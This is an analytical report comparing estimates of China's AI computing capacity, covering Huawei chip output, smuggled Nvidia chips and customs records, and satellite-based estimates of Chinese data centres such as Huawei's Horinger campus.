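ChinaTalk is most confident in its estimate of legal imports. The interval for domestic chips is wider, mainly because the conversion of Huawei's chips to H100e is uncertain. The figures for some smaller makers also stop around mid-2025, while those for Huawei seem to run to about the end of the year.

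The interval for the total is probably too wide. The lower ends of the four intervals add up to 1.75 million and the upper ends to 4.8 million, so ChinaTalk seems to have added them. The true total would be as low as 1.75 million only if all four estimates were far too high. If their errors are independent, the 90% interval is roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million. For the 1.8 million H100e located in China, adding the ends gives 1.1 to 3.0 million, and uncertainty about smuggled chips accounts for most of the width of that range.

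### China's share of the world total

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned more than 70%. Google alone owned the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, a quarter of the world total, so Chinese companies owned the equivalent of a little over 1 million.

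Epoch AI's estimate is far below ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100e because it leaves out smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and chips from Chinese makers other than Huawei. ChinaTalk's figure for the chips that both include is about 1.16 million H100e, or 5.8% of a world total of 20 million. The two estimates agree on these chips, but this adds little evidence because ChinaTalk took most of these numbers from Epoch AI.

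Epoch AI has since revised its data, according to its *Changelog* (2026). On 15 April it removed about 1 million H100e from the world total because it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, which raises China's share slightly. On 30 April it added smuggled Nvidia chips. Using ChinaTalk's estimate of the smuggled chips, China's share would be about 8%.

China's share therefore depends on which chips one counts. All chips located in China, including those from smaller makers, make up about 9% of the world total. ChinaTalk's statement that China has access to more than an eighth of the world's computing power also includes rented chips, most of which belong to foreign companies.

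Epoch AI also found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, measured by rated speed. In ChinaTalk's count, Huawei leads only among legally acquired chips, with 701,000 H100e to Nvidia's 441,000. When smuggled chips are included, Nvidia leads with about 890,000 H100e.

### Inferring Huawei's output from its memory supply

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. It bases the 2026 figure on estimates of how much memory Huawei can obtain.

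An AI chip combines memory with logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Most leading chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies. HBM has been harder for Huawei to get than logic dies. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Each 910C contains two of these dies, so they would be enough for almost 1.5 million 910Cs.

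Chinese companies also stockpiled about 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks of foreign HBM before US export controls on it took effect. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of them, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. It then subtracts the stacks Huawei used in late 2024 and 2025 for about 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight each. Those chips contain 6.1 million stacks, but Epoch AI also assumes that a fifth of chips fail during packaging, so Huawei would have needed 7.6 million. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, at ten stacks per working chip including losses.

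This result depends heavily on Huawei's share of the stockpile. The remainder would be enough for only about 150,000 chips if Huawei received 70% of the stacks, and for 410,000 if it received 90%.

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled HBM also went into 910Cs in 2025, leaving enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 chips in 2026. To estimate the amount smuggled, it took unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, assumed that sales of restricted HBM explained the excess, and divided that excess by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. Epoch AI calls this part highly speculative.

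Domestic HBM comes from the Chinese memory makers CXMT and XMC. By one industry estimate, CXMT will increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafer starts a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's output and all of XMC's, which is a tenth as large. It also assumes that a wafer takes five months to become a finished chip, so much of the 2026 expansion would not add to chip output until 2027.

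Huawei avoids the HBM shortage for half of its 2026 chips. The new Ascend 950PR probably uses a slower type of memory that CXMT already makes in large quantities. Huawei designed this chip for the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt. That stage depends less on memory speed than writing the answer does. A second version, the 950DT, has the same logic dies but uses HBM.

The next table lists Epoch AI's estimates for 2026. In the H100e values, a 950 of either version counts as 0.51 of an H100, and a 910C counts as 0.77.

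| Chip | Source of memory | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| **Total** | | **1,500,000** | **870,000** |

This is close to Epoch AI's own total of 880,000 H100e. The average chip in 2026 is weaker than in 2025 because the 950 has about two thirds of the 910C's rated speed. If all 800,000 chips in 2025 had been 910Cs, they would have equalled 616,000 H100e, and computing power would grow by 43% in 2026, compared with 88% for the number of chips. Some of the 2025 chips were slower 910Bs, so the true increase in computing power is somewhat larger.

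Huawei's 2026 output looks larger when measured by memory bandwidth. The 950PR can read 1.6 trillion bytes a second, the 910C about 3.2 trillion and the 950DT 4 trillion, compared with 3.3 trillion for an H100. By this measure, the 1.5 million chips equal about 1.2 million H100s.

The estimate of 1.5 million chips matches the number Huawei expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. The match is weak confirmation, because half of Epoch AI's estimate, the 750,000 950PR chips, also comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. Epoch AI's memory model supports only the other half. If Huawei missed its target for the 950PR, both figures would be too high.

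### Other estimates of Huawei's output

McGuire collected several forecasts for 2025 and made two scenarios of his own. His median scenario follows the highest public forecast he found, and his high scenario doubles it.

| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, all Chinese AI chips | 200,000 | – |
| SemiAnalysis | 200,000–300,000 | – |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000–400,000 | – |
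| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

The main disagreement is about how much memory Huawei could get. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025, enough for 750,000 910Cs, but that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory would limit it to 200,000–300,000 finished chips. Epoch AI believes stockpiled and smuggled memory made up for most of the shortage. It had the benefit of hindsight, since it was writing in 2026, while most of the lower figures were forecasts from mid-2025.

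For 2026, McGuire assumes that half of the chips are 910Cs and half are 950s. With that mix, his two scenarios come to about 640,000 and 1.3 million H100e. Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 is between the two.

Huawei's current output is a poor guide to later years because it relies on foreign parts. The 910C makes up more than half of the domestic total in ChinaTalk's count, and a teardown found that it contains TSMC logic dies and HBM from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. These chips still add to the capacity in China. But about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of that memory to run out in 2026. With HBM from Chinese makers alone, Huawei would reach only about 1 million H100e a year by 2028.

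### Foreign chips delivered in 2026

ChinaTalk's April count left out pending orders for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Since then, the US government has licensed far more H200s than have reached mainland China. If each of the ten approved companies could buy the 100,000 chips that James reported, the licences would cover a million H200s.

In mid-July, Kessler reported minimal H200 exports to mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). By 19 August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). If all ten approved companies had received that many by early November, the mainland would have had about 100,000.

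Nvidia's licensed sales of $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October amount to at most about 120,000 chips. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) gives the same sales figure. These sales were about 2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion data-centre revenue that quarter.

Nvidia's August forecast for the quarter assumed no revenue from data-centre chips in China, even though the first H200s had already shipped there, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026).

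Legal H200 deliveries in 2026 therefore probably total between 20,000 and 120,000 H100e, at most 7% of the capacity that ChinaTalk located in China. McGuire had calculated the effects of exporting 3 million H200s in 2026, at least 25 times the number consistent with Nvidia's accounts. It is unclear how many of AMD's chips have arrived since April.

If Beijing let in the 600,000 H200s reportedly stockpiled in Hong Kong, they would add a third to ChinaTalk's figure for the mainland. But hardly any H200s had reached Hong Kong by mid-July, so nearly all of the reported stockpile would have had to arrive in less than four months.

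### Possible errors in the chip counts

**Real speed.** Rated speeds may overstate how fast Chinese chips run in practice. If the 910C counted as 0.6 H100e, in line with DeepSeek's finding, ChinaTalk's domestic total would fall by 12%, to about 795,000 H100e. The shortfall may be much greater in large training runs. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

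**Chips not yet installed.** The delay between sale and installation matters most when output is growing quickly. A three-month delay would leave about 220,000 H100e of Huawei's 2026 production not yet in use.

Like ChinaTalk, Epoch AI doesn't subtract worn-out chips, and it expects this to make little difference to the world total because most chips are new. China's legal imports are older, and nearly half of their H100e comes from chips that Nvidia and AMD sold before the controls of October 2023. But if a tenth of those earlier chips had failed, the loss would be only about 22,000 H100e.

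**Missing chips.** ChinaTalk leaves out Tsingmicro, Sunrise and other small Chinese chipmakers, which have shipped at least 10,000 chips each. At 0.15 H100e per chip, 10,000 chips would add just 1,500 H100e. ChinaTalk may be missing more capacity from older and cheaper foreign chips. Epoch AI's data for Nvidia begin in 2022, so if ChinaTalk took its A100 figure from there, it may have missed purchases in 2020 and 2021. ChinaTalk also doesn't list the V100, the A100's predecessor.

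ChinaTalk counts only 4.4 million legally imported and domestic chips since 2020, although IDC counted about 2.7 million sold in 2024 alone. IDC probably includes many less powerful cards that ChinaTalk leaves out. Every million of these cards would add 100,000 H100e if they averaged a tenth of an H100's computing power.

### Comparison with the official total

ChinaTalk estimates that China has 1.8 million H100e, 13% more than the 1.6 million implied by the official figure for the end of 2025. Without smuggled chips, its estimate would be 1.4 million, somewhat less than the official figure implies. The two methods give similar results, although they may cover different chips.

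The official total has grown faster than the estimated supply of chips. Between the end of 2025 and July 2026, the National Data Administration's figure rose by 860 EFLOPS, or about 870,000 H100e. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about that much in all of 2026. At a steady pace, Huawei would have made 510,000 by the end of July. Other Chinese makers would add about 130,000 if they produced a fifth of domestic computing power, as Epoch AI assumes. Hardly any H200s had reached China by then.

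That leaves about 230,000 H100e unexplained. Smuggled chips, chips from 2025 that went into service late, or facilities that the agency counted for the first time could account for part of it. Huawei may also have made more chips than Epoch AI estimates. If it made far fewer, as in McGuire's median case, the gap would be larger.

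## Estimates of smuggled chips and evidence from customs records

Smuggled chips are the most uncertain part of the capacity located in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk counts about 1.37 million H100e of legally imported and domestic chips. Smuggled chips would therefore make up about a third of the total at the median estimate, less than a fifth at the lower end of the interval and more than half at the upper end.

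The estimate covers only chips physically smuggled into China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways, by adding up chips that had disappeared from legal supply chains outside China and by estimating grey-market sales inside the country. Because most of the inputs are uncertain, it repeatedly drew random values for them and used the spread of the results as its interval.

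### Known cases of diverted chips

Epoch AI listed 12 alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and press investigations. It left out shipments known to have failed. The cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two of them account for 89% of the H100e.

| Case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | about 80,000 | about 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 |
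| Ten smaller cases | about 27,000 | about 30,000 |
| **Total** | **about 157,000** | **about 282,000** |

Supermicro is an American company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. US prosecutors allege that some of its employees sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, which passed them on to China. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, an analysis from a British think tank, says that police arrested a co-founder of Supermicro and two colleagues on 19 March 2026. The accused allegedly forged documents and used dummy equipment to pass audits.

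The indictment gives an explicit figure only for April and May 2025, when it says $510 million of servers reached China. But prosecutors also allege that most of the servers the front company ordered at the defendants' direction went there, so Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of servers reached China.

The evidence against Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is weaker. From its founding in 2023 to November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth $4.6 billion. Nvidia found only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage or at a site that Nvidia didn't inspect. Epoch AI therefore allows for anywhere from zero to 50,000 smuggled chips. It assumes that 80% of the missing chips were B200s. If they were all H100s, they would amount to 50,000 H100e instead of 111,000.

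C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. Megaspeed has since announced an inventory audit to account for all its restricted GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

The smaller cases range from six A100s handled by a college student to about 10,000 H100s linked to a company called Aperia. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations.

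### How the detection rate drives the result

Epoch AI reduces the 282,000 H100e to allow for false or exaggerated reports, then increases the result to allow for undiscovered smuggling. It assumes that about 80% of the reported volume is accurate. Its median estimate for the share of smuggling that has been discovered is 25%, with a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, although a note in the same report gives the upper end as 60%.

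If three quarters of the Supermicro chips and half of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China, the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges, they would amount to roughly 106,000 and 55,000 H100e respectively. The smaller cases would bring the total to 191,000, and taking 80% of this leaves 153,000. If journalists and investigators detected a quarter of all smuggling, the true total would be four times as large, or about 610,000 H100e.

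The table repeats the calculation for other detection rates and for different shares of the missing Megaspeed chips.

| Detection rate | No Megaspeed chips reached China | Half did | All did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 140,000 H100e | 190,000 | 250,000 |
| 60% | 180,000 | 260,000 | 330,000 |
| 25% | 430,000 | 610,000 | 790,000 |
| 10% | 1.09 million | 1.53 million | 1.97 million |

Epoch AI's full simulation of diverted chips gives a median of 530,000 H100 equivalents, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying only the detection rate, while assuming that half of the Megaspeed chips reached China, gives almost the same range.

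Little direct evidence exists for this rate. Epoch AI used detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%) as a guide. It expects investigators to detect a larger share of chip smuggling than of some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments.

Epoch AI seems to apply the same detection rate to schemes of every size, but billion-dollar schemes are probably easier to discover than small ones. If investigators had found every scheme as large as the two biggest and only a tenth of the smaller ones, the total would be about 370,000 H100e. That is well below Epoch AI's median, even though a tenth is the lowest detection rate in its range.

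Cases can also take a long time to become public, which would make the true total higher. BISI describes the arrest of three people in March 2026 over 750 servers worth about $170 million. That case doesn't seem to be on Epoch AI's list. Tom's Hardware later reported charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. If each server had eight chips, the two cases would involve about 13,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number on the list.

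### Sales on the grey market in China

Selling export-controlled chips is legal within China, so sellers can advertise and journalists can find them. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported finding more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. One seller told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000.

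Epoch AI estimates the size of the market by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips. The midpoints of these ranges, on a logarithmic scale, are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips, which gives 120,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and that buyers arrange the rest themselves, which raises the total to about 145,000. A few very large sellers would raise it further, because they push average sales per seller above the midpoint.

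The range for 2025 is wider, at 20 to 200 sellers, because fewer journalists counted them that year. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of AI chips between April and July 2025, when the United States had halted H20 exports. One seller, Gate of the Era, handled almost $400 million of this. Epoch AI therefore allows for each seller to have sold chips at a rate of up to 40,000 a year during those months.

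This method could count some chips twice, because sellers may trade with one another before a chip reaches its user. Some shops may also advertise chips they don't have.

In early December 2026, a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips cost $3 million in China, more than double the American price, according to The Star's *Nvidia servers hit US$3mil in China’s grey market as US closes loopholes* (2026). Epoch AI's report in April put grey-market prices at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's. Supply may have tightened since then, but the higher price could also reflect stronger demand, and it doesn't show how many servers are being sold.

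### Combining the two methods

The grey-market method gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combined this estimate with the estimate of diverted chips by averaging random draws from both. Epoch AI gave more weight to the estimate of diverted chips because the indictments contain specific quantities.

The combined median of 660,000 H100e is higher than the simple average of the two medians, 615,000, even though the lower estimate has more weight. This is because both distributions have a long tail of very high values, and a very high draw from one pulls up the average even when the draw from the other is ordinary.

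Averaging the two methods' estimates also narrows the interval, and its lower end of 290,000 H100e is above that of either method. The narrower interval is justified only if the methods' errors are unrelated, but both methods rely partly on the same press investigations, and five of the 12 diversion cases also appear in the evidence on resale. The interval therefore probably understates the uncertainty.

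### Why the earlier estimates are not independent

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100e covers 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI compares its results with these estimates, and the next table gives the medians with 90% intervals in brackets.

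| Period and unit | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2025, chips | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, H100e | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Both years, H100e | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

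Epoch AI's total is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's. About half of the difference comes from a higher chip count, and the rest from assuming the chips were more powerful. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s, while ChinaTalk assumes a larger share of H100s. The Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times report both support the view that a large share of the chips were newer models.

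The three estimates are not fully independent, which weakens the evidence from their rough agreement. ChinaTalk based its 2025 projection on the CNAS figure for 2024. Epoch AI's grey-market method follows the CNAS method and reuses its range for the number of sellers in 2024 and most of its range for their sales. If journalists in 2024 overestimated the number of active sellers, all three estimates would be too high. The list of diverted chips is the main new evidence, and the estimate based on it depends on the detection rate.

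*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. This is probably Epoch AI's figure of 466,000 chips for the two years, or ChinaTalk's 452,000 H100e with the unit changed to chips, so it shouldn't count as a fourth estimate.

### Nvidia's position

Nvidia long maintained that there was "no evidence of chip diversion", a statement quoted in a Tom's Hardware article on Chinese companies training models in Malaysia. In Senate testimony in December 2026, Jensen Huang acknowledged for the first time that Nvidia's advanced AI chips had been smuggled to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026), and blamed a "very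 complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

Senators from both parties also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

Huang's statement is more credible because evidence of smuggling strengthens the case for tighter controls on his company's sales. But it doesn't show whether the total is closer to 290,000 or 1.6 million H100e. Nvidia may not know the number, since server makers such as Supermicro resell many of its chips. Inspections are also imperfect. One broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia's staff had to check the installation in person, yet Epoch AI lists it among the diverted chips.

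### What customs records show about Malaysia

Customs statistics can reveal smuggling even when investigators haven't identified the smugglers. A shipment between two countries should appear in the exporter's records and again in the importer's. Researchers compare the two sets, known as mirror data, to look for goods that only one country recorded.

In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

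Smuggling could produce this pattern because a smuggler has more reason to mislead customs officers in Malaysia than in China. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits and at least 30 days' notice for exports of advanced American AI chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025). US rules already prohibited shipping these chips to China without an American licence.

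Malaysian customs officers have caught shippers using false labels. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that in June 2026 officers seized 72 servers, worth 52.9 million ringgit, that were described in shipping papers as "computer components". In October officials announced that they had intercepted another $12.2 million of servers, declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Both shipments were bound for elsewhere in Asia, but the reports don't name China as the destination.

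These seizures are small compared with the estimated trade. If the 72 servers had eight chips each, they contained 576 chips, which is fewer than smugglers moved on an average day in 2025 according to Epoch AI's median estimate.

The $3.2 billion gap also has possible innocent explanations:

- **Indirect routes.** China records imports by the country where the goods were made, while exporters usually record the destination they know of. If a factory in Malaysia sent servers to China through Singapore or Hong Kong, China could record them as Malaysian while Malaysia recorded an export to Singapore or Hong Kong.
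- **Different categories.** One country may classify a partly assembled machine as a server and the other may classify it as parts.
- **Free-trade zones.** Goods that only pass through such a zone may be missing from Malaysia's export figures.
- **Shipping costs and timing.** Import values normally include freight and insurance, and goods that leave in December may arrive in January. These differences are usually too small to explain a sixfold gap.

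Some of the servers may also have been legal, because Nvidia could sell H20s to China without a special licence until April 2025, and many servers contain no AI chips. Monthly records by server type and route would help to distinguish these explanations from smuggling.

Even if the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of smuggled AI servers, it would account for only 10–27% of Epoch AI's median estimate. That sum would buy about 180,000 H100e at the mix of chips and prices in the Supermicro case, or 64,000 if the chips were H100s declared at a grey-market price of $50,000 each. Adding these amounts to the known cases could count some chips twice, because the gap may include chips missing from Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia.

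Shipments into Malaysia are even harder to interpret. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computers to Malaysia in March 2025, up 366% from a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. Some of these computers may have gone on to China, but Malaysia was also building data centres, and buyers were hurrying to get chips before a planned US rule took effect. That month's shipments were worth half as much as all the servers China recorded importing from Malaysia in two years.

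Records of individual shipments are more specific but cover very little of the trade. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth $13.4 million, less than 1% of the value in the Supermicro case. C4ADS counted only chips named explicitly in the documents, so it would have missed falsely labeled shipments.

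Chinese purchasing records show where some restricted chips end up. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* reports that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. One contract was to supply four A100s to CAICT, the think tank that publishes many of China's official computing figures. A purchase doesn't prove recent smuggling, however, because a dealer could have imported an A100 before the October 2022 controls.

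### Why China has 10% of AI chips by location but 5% by ownership

Epoch AI has also used customs records to estimate where the world's AI chips end up. Its AI Chip Imports explorer, released on 27 October 2026, combines trade data with estimates of domestic production. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI updated the underlying data on 12 November.

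The 10% share covers computing capacity located in China, while the earlier figure of just over 5% from Epoch AI covers Chinese-owned capacity and leaves out smuggled chips and chips from smaller Chinese makers.

Adding the missing chips brings the two figures close together. China's share rises to about 9% using ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggled chips, and to 10% using Epoch AI's median estimate.

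This match does not confirm the smuggling estimate. The difference between 9% and 10% is too small to favour either figure, and the customs data may run further into 2026 than the ownership data. Converting trade values into chips also requires assumptions about prices and models. The customs data may omit smuggled servers that entered China under a false label.

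## What satellite images and site records show about individual data centres

Chip sales and customs records don't show where in China the chips are. Satellite images can help locate the largest AI data centres, whose cooling equipment is usually visible from above. The largest running Chinese site described below, in Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 123,000 H100e, about 5% of the official national total. Companies have announced or begun several larger sites, but they may not have enough chips to fill them.

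### From cooling equipment to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts turn images into H100e. They look for cooling units, backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. They then count the cooling units and their fans, and use the specifications of hundreds of products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. Servers turn almost all their electricity into heat, so the cooling capacity reveals the IT power, which is the power available to the servers and network:

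IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google data centre in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

The next step is to divide the IT power by the power each chip needs:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for the rest of the servers and the network)

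For chips from makers other than Nvidia, Epoch AI sets this second overhead at 1.74. It usually infers the chip type from what the owner could have bought a few months earlier.

Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause much larger errors. Its analysts first estimated an unrealistic 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Some data centres also have no visible fans. Permits often help correct such errors in the United States, but Epoch AI relies mainly on images, company disclosures and local government notices for the Chinese sites below.

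### Huawei's Horinger campus

The best-documented Chinese site is Huawei's campus in the Horinger New Area in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The buildings in the North zone have far fewer cooling towers than the others, so they probably don't hold powerful AI chips, and the paper's estimate leaves them out.

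The table follows the timeline in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026. The H100e and power figures are running totals for the campus.

| Date | Building added | H100e | IT power | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2025 | 1 | 19,000 | 42 MW | Moving fans |
| 12 May 2026 | 4 | 41,000 | 87 MW | Moving fans, parked cars |
| 18 August 2026 | 5 | 81,000 | 170 MW | Moving fans |
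| 22 December 2026 (projected) | 2 | 104,000 | 216 MW | Completion notice, plus three months to install servers |
| February 2028 (projected) | 6 | 141,000 | 351 MW | Construction times of similar buildings |

A satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments, so the blades of a turning fan appear in a different position in each colour. In March 2026 the analysts also saw what looked like water vapour above Building 1. These signs show that a building is giving off heat, but not how many of its racks contain servers.

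To allow for empty racks, Epoch AI multiplies the capacity by about 76%, the reported share of rack space in use across the Horinger New Area. The cooling equipment on the four completed buildings could support 286 MW of IT power, which this adjustment reduces to 216 MW. Without the adjustment, the estimate for the three buildings already running would be about 107,000 H100e instead of 81,000. If half their racks were full, it would be about 53,000.

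The 76% is an average for an area where China Mobile, China Telecom and the China Meteorological Administration also have projects, according to China Daily. Huawei's AI buildings could be fuller or emptier than that. Building 5 provides about half of the estimated 81,000 H100e, and it may still have been filling up in August.

Cottier and Bye estimate that the campus has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 Ascend 910Bs, assuming four months between sale and installation. Their 90% interval for total capacity is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. They consider the estimate plausible because the campus would need only 11% of the 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026. This shows Huawei had made enough chips, but not that it installed them at Horinger.

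The projection for Building 6 depends on a reported capacity of 100,000 accelerators. Epoch AI assumes they will be Ascend 950DTs and again applies the 76% figure. One report suggests that the campus could eventually have 50 buildings, but Huawei hasn't confirmed this.

Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. By late November Epoch AI estimated Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100e and 1,246 MW, which lowers Horinger's share to 5.5%. Colossus 2 has about seven times as much IT power and gets 2.5 times as many H100e from each megawatt, so Horinger would still have less computing capacity if it only matched Colossus 2's power.

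### How the assumed chip changes the result

Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. One is Huawei's campus in Wuhu, Anhui province. The other belongs to the data-centre operator VNET and is in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts the VNET site at 123,000 H100e and 221 MW.

The evidence for VNET's site is weaker than for Horinger. The images show when the buildings were finished, and Epoch AI assumes each began running three months later. It names ByteDance as the owner and user of the chips but marks both as speculative. It also assumes the chips are Ascend 910Cs, which would give the site about 160,000 of them, a quarter of all the 910Cs ChinaTalk counted up to about the end of 2025. That is a large share for one campus, and some of the chips may be Nvidia's instead.

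The two Inner Mongolian estimates also seem to use different assumptions. The estimate for VNET's site works out to 557 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 484 for the Horinger buildings that have only 910Cs. At Horinger's ratio, VNET's site would have 107,000 H100e. Epoch AI doesn't mention an adjustment for empty racks at VNET's site, and applying the 76% as well would reduce the figure to about 81,000, the same as Horinger's. It is therefore uncertain which site has more computing capacity.

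The estimated computing capacity of Alibaba's data centre in Zhangbei, north-west of Beijing, depends heavily on which chip it is assumed to use. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* gives it 169 MW, almost the same as Horinger, but only 32,000 H100e because it assumes that the chips are Nvidia H20s. A copy of Epoch AI's dataset published by Globaïa (2026) gives the assumed number of chips as 213,211. Epoch AI originally listed 66,000 H100e and 85 MW for the first half of the site. It later reduced the 66,000 to 16,000 without changing the power, so it had presumably assumed a faster chip at first.

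If VNET's site also used H20s, it would have only about 42,000 H100e. Satellite images can't show which chips the site uses, because the cooling equipment looks the same whichever chips are inside.

| Site | H100e | IT power | Assumed chips | Main weakness of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNET, Ulanqab | 123,000 | 221 MW | Ascend 910C | Owner and chip type uncertain |
| Huawei, Horinger | 81,000 | 170 MW | Mostly Ascend 910C | Occupancy taken from an area average |
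| Alibaba, Zhangbei | 32,000 | 169 MW | Nvidia H20 | Chip type uncertain |

### Sites that are planned or only partly running

Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer, has a data centre designed for about 1 GW that is partly running. Tom's Hardware reports that the site uses only Chinese chips. At Horinger, each chip needs about 1.5 kW of IT power, including its share of the server and network. At that rate, a gigawatt of IT power would support about 670,000 Ascend 910Cs, or 480,000 if the gigawatt includes cooling and other overheads. Huawei shipped around 812,000 AI chips of all kinds in 2025, so filling the site would take well over half of that year's shipments.

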